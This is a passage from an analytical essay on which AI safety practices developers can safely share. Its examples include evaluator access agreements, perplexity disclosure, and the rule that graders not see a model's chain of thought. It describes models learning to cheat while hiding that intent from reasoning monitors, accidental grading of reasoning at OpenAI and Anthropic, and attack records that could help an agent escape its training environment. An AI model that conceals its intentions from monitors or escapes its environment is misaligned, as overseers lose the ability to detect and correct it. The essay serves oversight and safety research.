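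OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. Withholding the details of a flaw from the public makes sense, since an attacker could use them before OpenAI had fixed it. But OpenAI could also remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Other companies could learn from the summary that such flaws exist, but they probably couldn't learn enough to find their own.

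In November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI, describes a secure workplace on OpenAI's premises and set periods for publication and responsible disclosure, which normally means telling the owner about a flaw before telling the public. Apollo's terms are more open than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

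The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In September, Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The companies worry that evaluators with that much access could take secrets to rivals, according to CNA.

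OpenAI has also deliberately disclosed some information about its progress by publishing how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that OpenAI wants developers to use perplexity, along with other tests, to set shared limits. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed a limit. OpenAI meant to disclose capability here, which would normally count against sharing. Guest and Williams likewise exclude deliberate releases from what they call unintended disclosure, and note that openness about military capabilities has sometimes made relations between countries more stable.

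A rival can learn from perplexity scores roughly how fast OpenAI is progressing, but not how to catch up. Their value for safety is also limited. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check them because they come from OpenAI's internal code. Releasing that code might make the measure more useful for agreeing on limits, but it could also reveal more about how the company works.

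### A rule that fits in a sentence

In September 2026 OpenAI published the practice of withholding a model's reasoning from the automated grader, the program that scores the model's work during training. This practice is much easier to share than a monitoring system.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose a model writes that it is going to cheat on a programming task. A grader that reads this may give it a low score, and the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. Its reasoning would then look better, but it would still cheat, and the developer would have lost a warning. If the grader sees only the finished work, it puts no direct pressure on the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls a model that writes down its intention to cheat more "monitorable" than one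 that leaves it out.

The rule is one of the guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports the rule along with other advice, such as keeping records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter.

The rule adds very little proliferation harm. It tells developers to give up a source of feedback, so it doesn't make their models more capable, and it hardly reveals how advanced OpenAI's own models are. The two small risks are that a developer that can read honest reasoning may find and fix other problems in training faster, and may trust its models with riskier work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing the rule prevents 3 units of accident harm and adds 0.05 units of proliferation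 harm. Anyone with a weight below 60 would publish it. If the proliferation harm were ten times as large, the limit would still be 6.

The benefit is harder to estimate, because developers may know the rule and still break it. Redwood Research reported in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic had made this mistake more than once ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). Redwood noted that preserving the ability to read this reasoning had not been a top priority for Anthropic, because its risk assessments didn't rely much on it. The article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. OpenAI then built an automated system to scan its past training runs and found that it had made the mistake too.

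In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI reported no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept its rule against such grading. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The review says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. It puts the chance that the training taught the models not to mention worrying goals at perhaps 3%. It also reports that graders saw the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three Anthropic models.

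A developer that wants to follow the rule may therefore need both the sentence and software that checks what its graders can see. OpenAI could describe its scanner at little risk. A simple version would look for the model's reasoning in the text the grader receives, and a competent engineer could build it from a short description. The full code might reveal how OpenAI organizes its training, and other developers would have to adapt it to their own systems anyway.

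One of OpenAI's other recommendations would be riskier to share in full. The company uses its strongest models to attack the closed environments in which it trains them, to find and repair weaknesses. OpenAI can safely recommend this practice to other developers. A record of successful attacks would help them more, but it could also help an agent or a hacker escape from a similar environment.

Redwood's review also points out that OpenAI chose not to publish how much reinforcement learning it did in total, which is commercially sensitive. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, and whether this could have changed the model depends on that total. Redwood guesses that the training run may have contained ten trillion tokens. If seeing the reasoning changed the grader's verdict in 1% of the affected attempts, about 1.5 billion tokens of training could have pushed the model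 to hide something. Redwood thinks even this may be more reinforcement learning than researchers used in almost any of the experiments on how quickly monitorability declines.

The exact figure would help outsiders judge whether the mistake was harmless, but competitors would also learn from it how much computing power OpenAI devotes to this kind of training. OpenAI could show the figure to an outside reviewer in confidence, as it showed its monitoring system to METR and Redwood. The reviewer could then publish a judgement without the figure, and readers would have to decide whether to trust the reviewer.
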